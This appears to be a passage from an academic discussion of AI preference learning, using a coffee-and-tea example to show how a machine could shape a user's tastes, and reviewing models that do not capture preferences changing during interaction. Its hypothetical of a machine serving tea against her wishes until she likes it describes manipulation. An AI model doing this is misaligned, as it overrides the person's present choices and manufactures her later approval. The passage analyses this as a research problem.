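Suppose coffee is worth 1 a day to her and tea 0.4, but after 30 days of tea she would value tea at 1.2, with coffee still at 1. If the machine judges the whole year by her present tastes, it should serve coffee every day. If it judges each day by her tastes on that day, coffee totals 365 over the year and tea totals 30 × 0.4 + 335 × 1.2 = 414, so it should serve her tea against her wishes until she likes it. She would approve next month, but that would be poor evidence that the machine was right, because the machine caused her approval.

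People often want their tastes to change. Someone might ask for tea because she hopes to grow fond of it and sleep better, so serving her tea for a month helps her. If the machine chose tea because it is easier to make, serving it for a month is closer to manipulation. The cups served and her later requests could be much the same in both cases, so the machine would need to know what she thinks about the change in her tastes, and she may not have thought about it yet.

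The assistive bandit comes closest to learning preferences together, since neither the human nor the machine knows at the start what she likes and both have to act to find out. Chan and colleagues introduce it by observing that preferences change with experience, but the model fixes each option's average payoff before the first round, and only her knowledge of it changes. When the machine serves tea again after a bad pot, it helps her discover a preference she already had. Her requests could have changed in the same way if drinking ten cups had instead made her like tea.

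The other models don't represent preferences that form during the interaction either. In the partially observable games that Emmons and colleagues define, the reward parameter stays the same throughout. In the model of forced choices by Benavoli and colleagues, the weights she puts on alertness and sleep vary at random from one choice to the next, whatever the machine does. A model of preferences that form during the interaction would have to describe how her tastes respond to the machine's actions. It would also need a standard for judging the result, and her choices alone can't supply one, because the choices she makes before and after the change support different answers.
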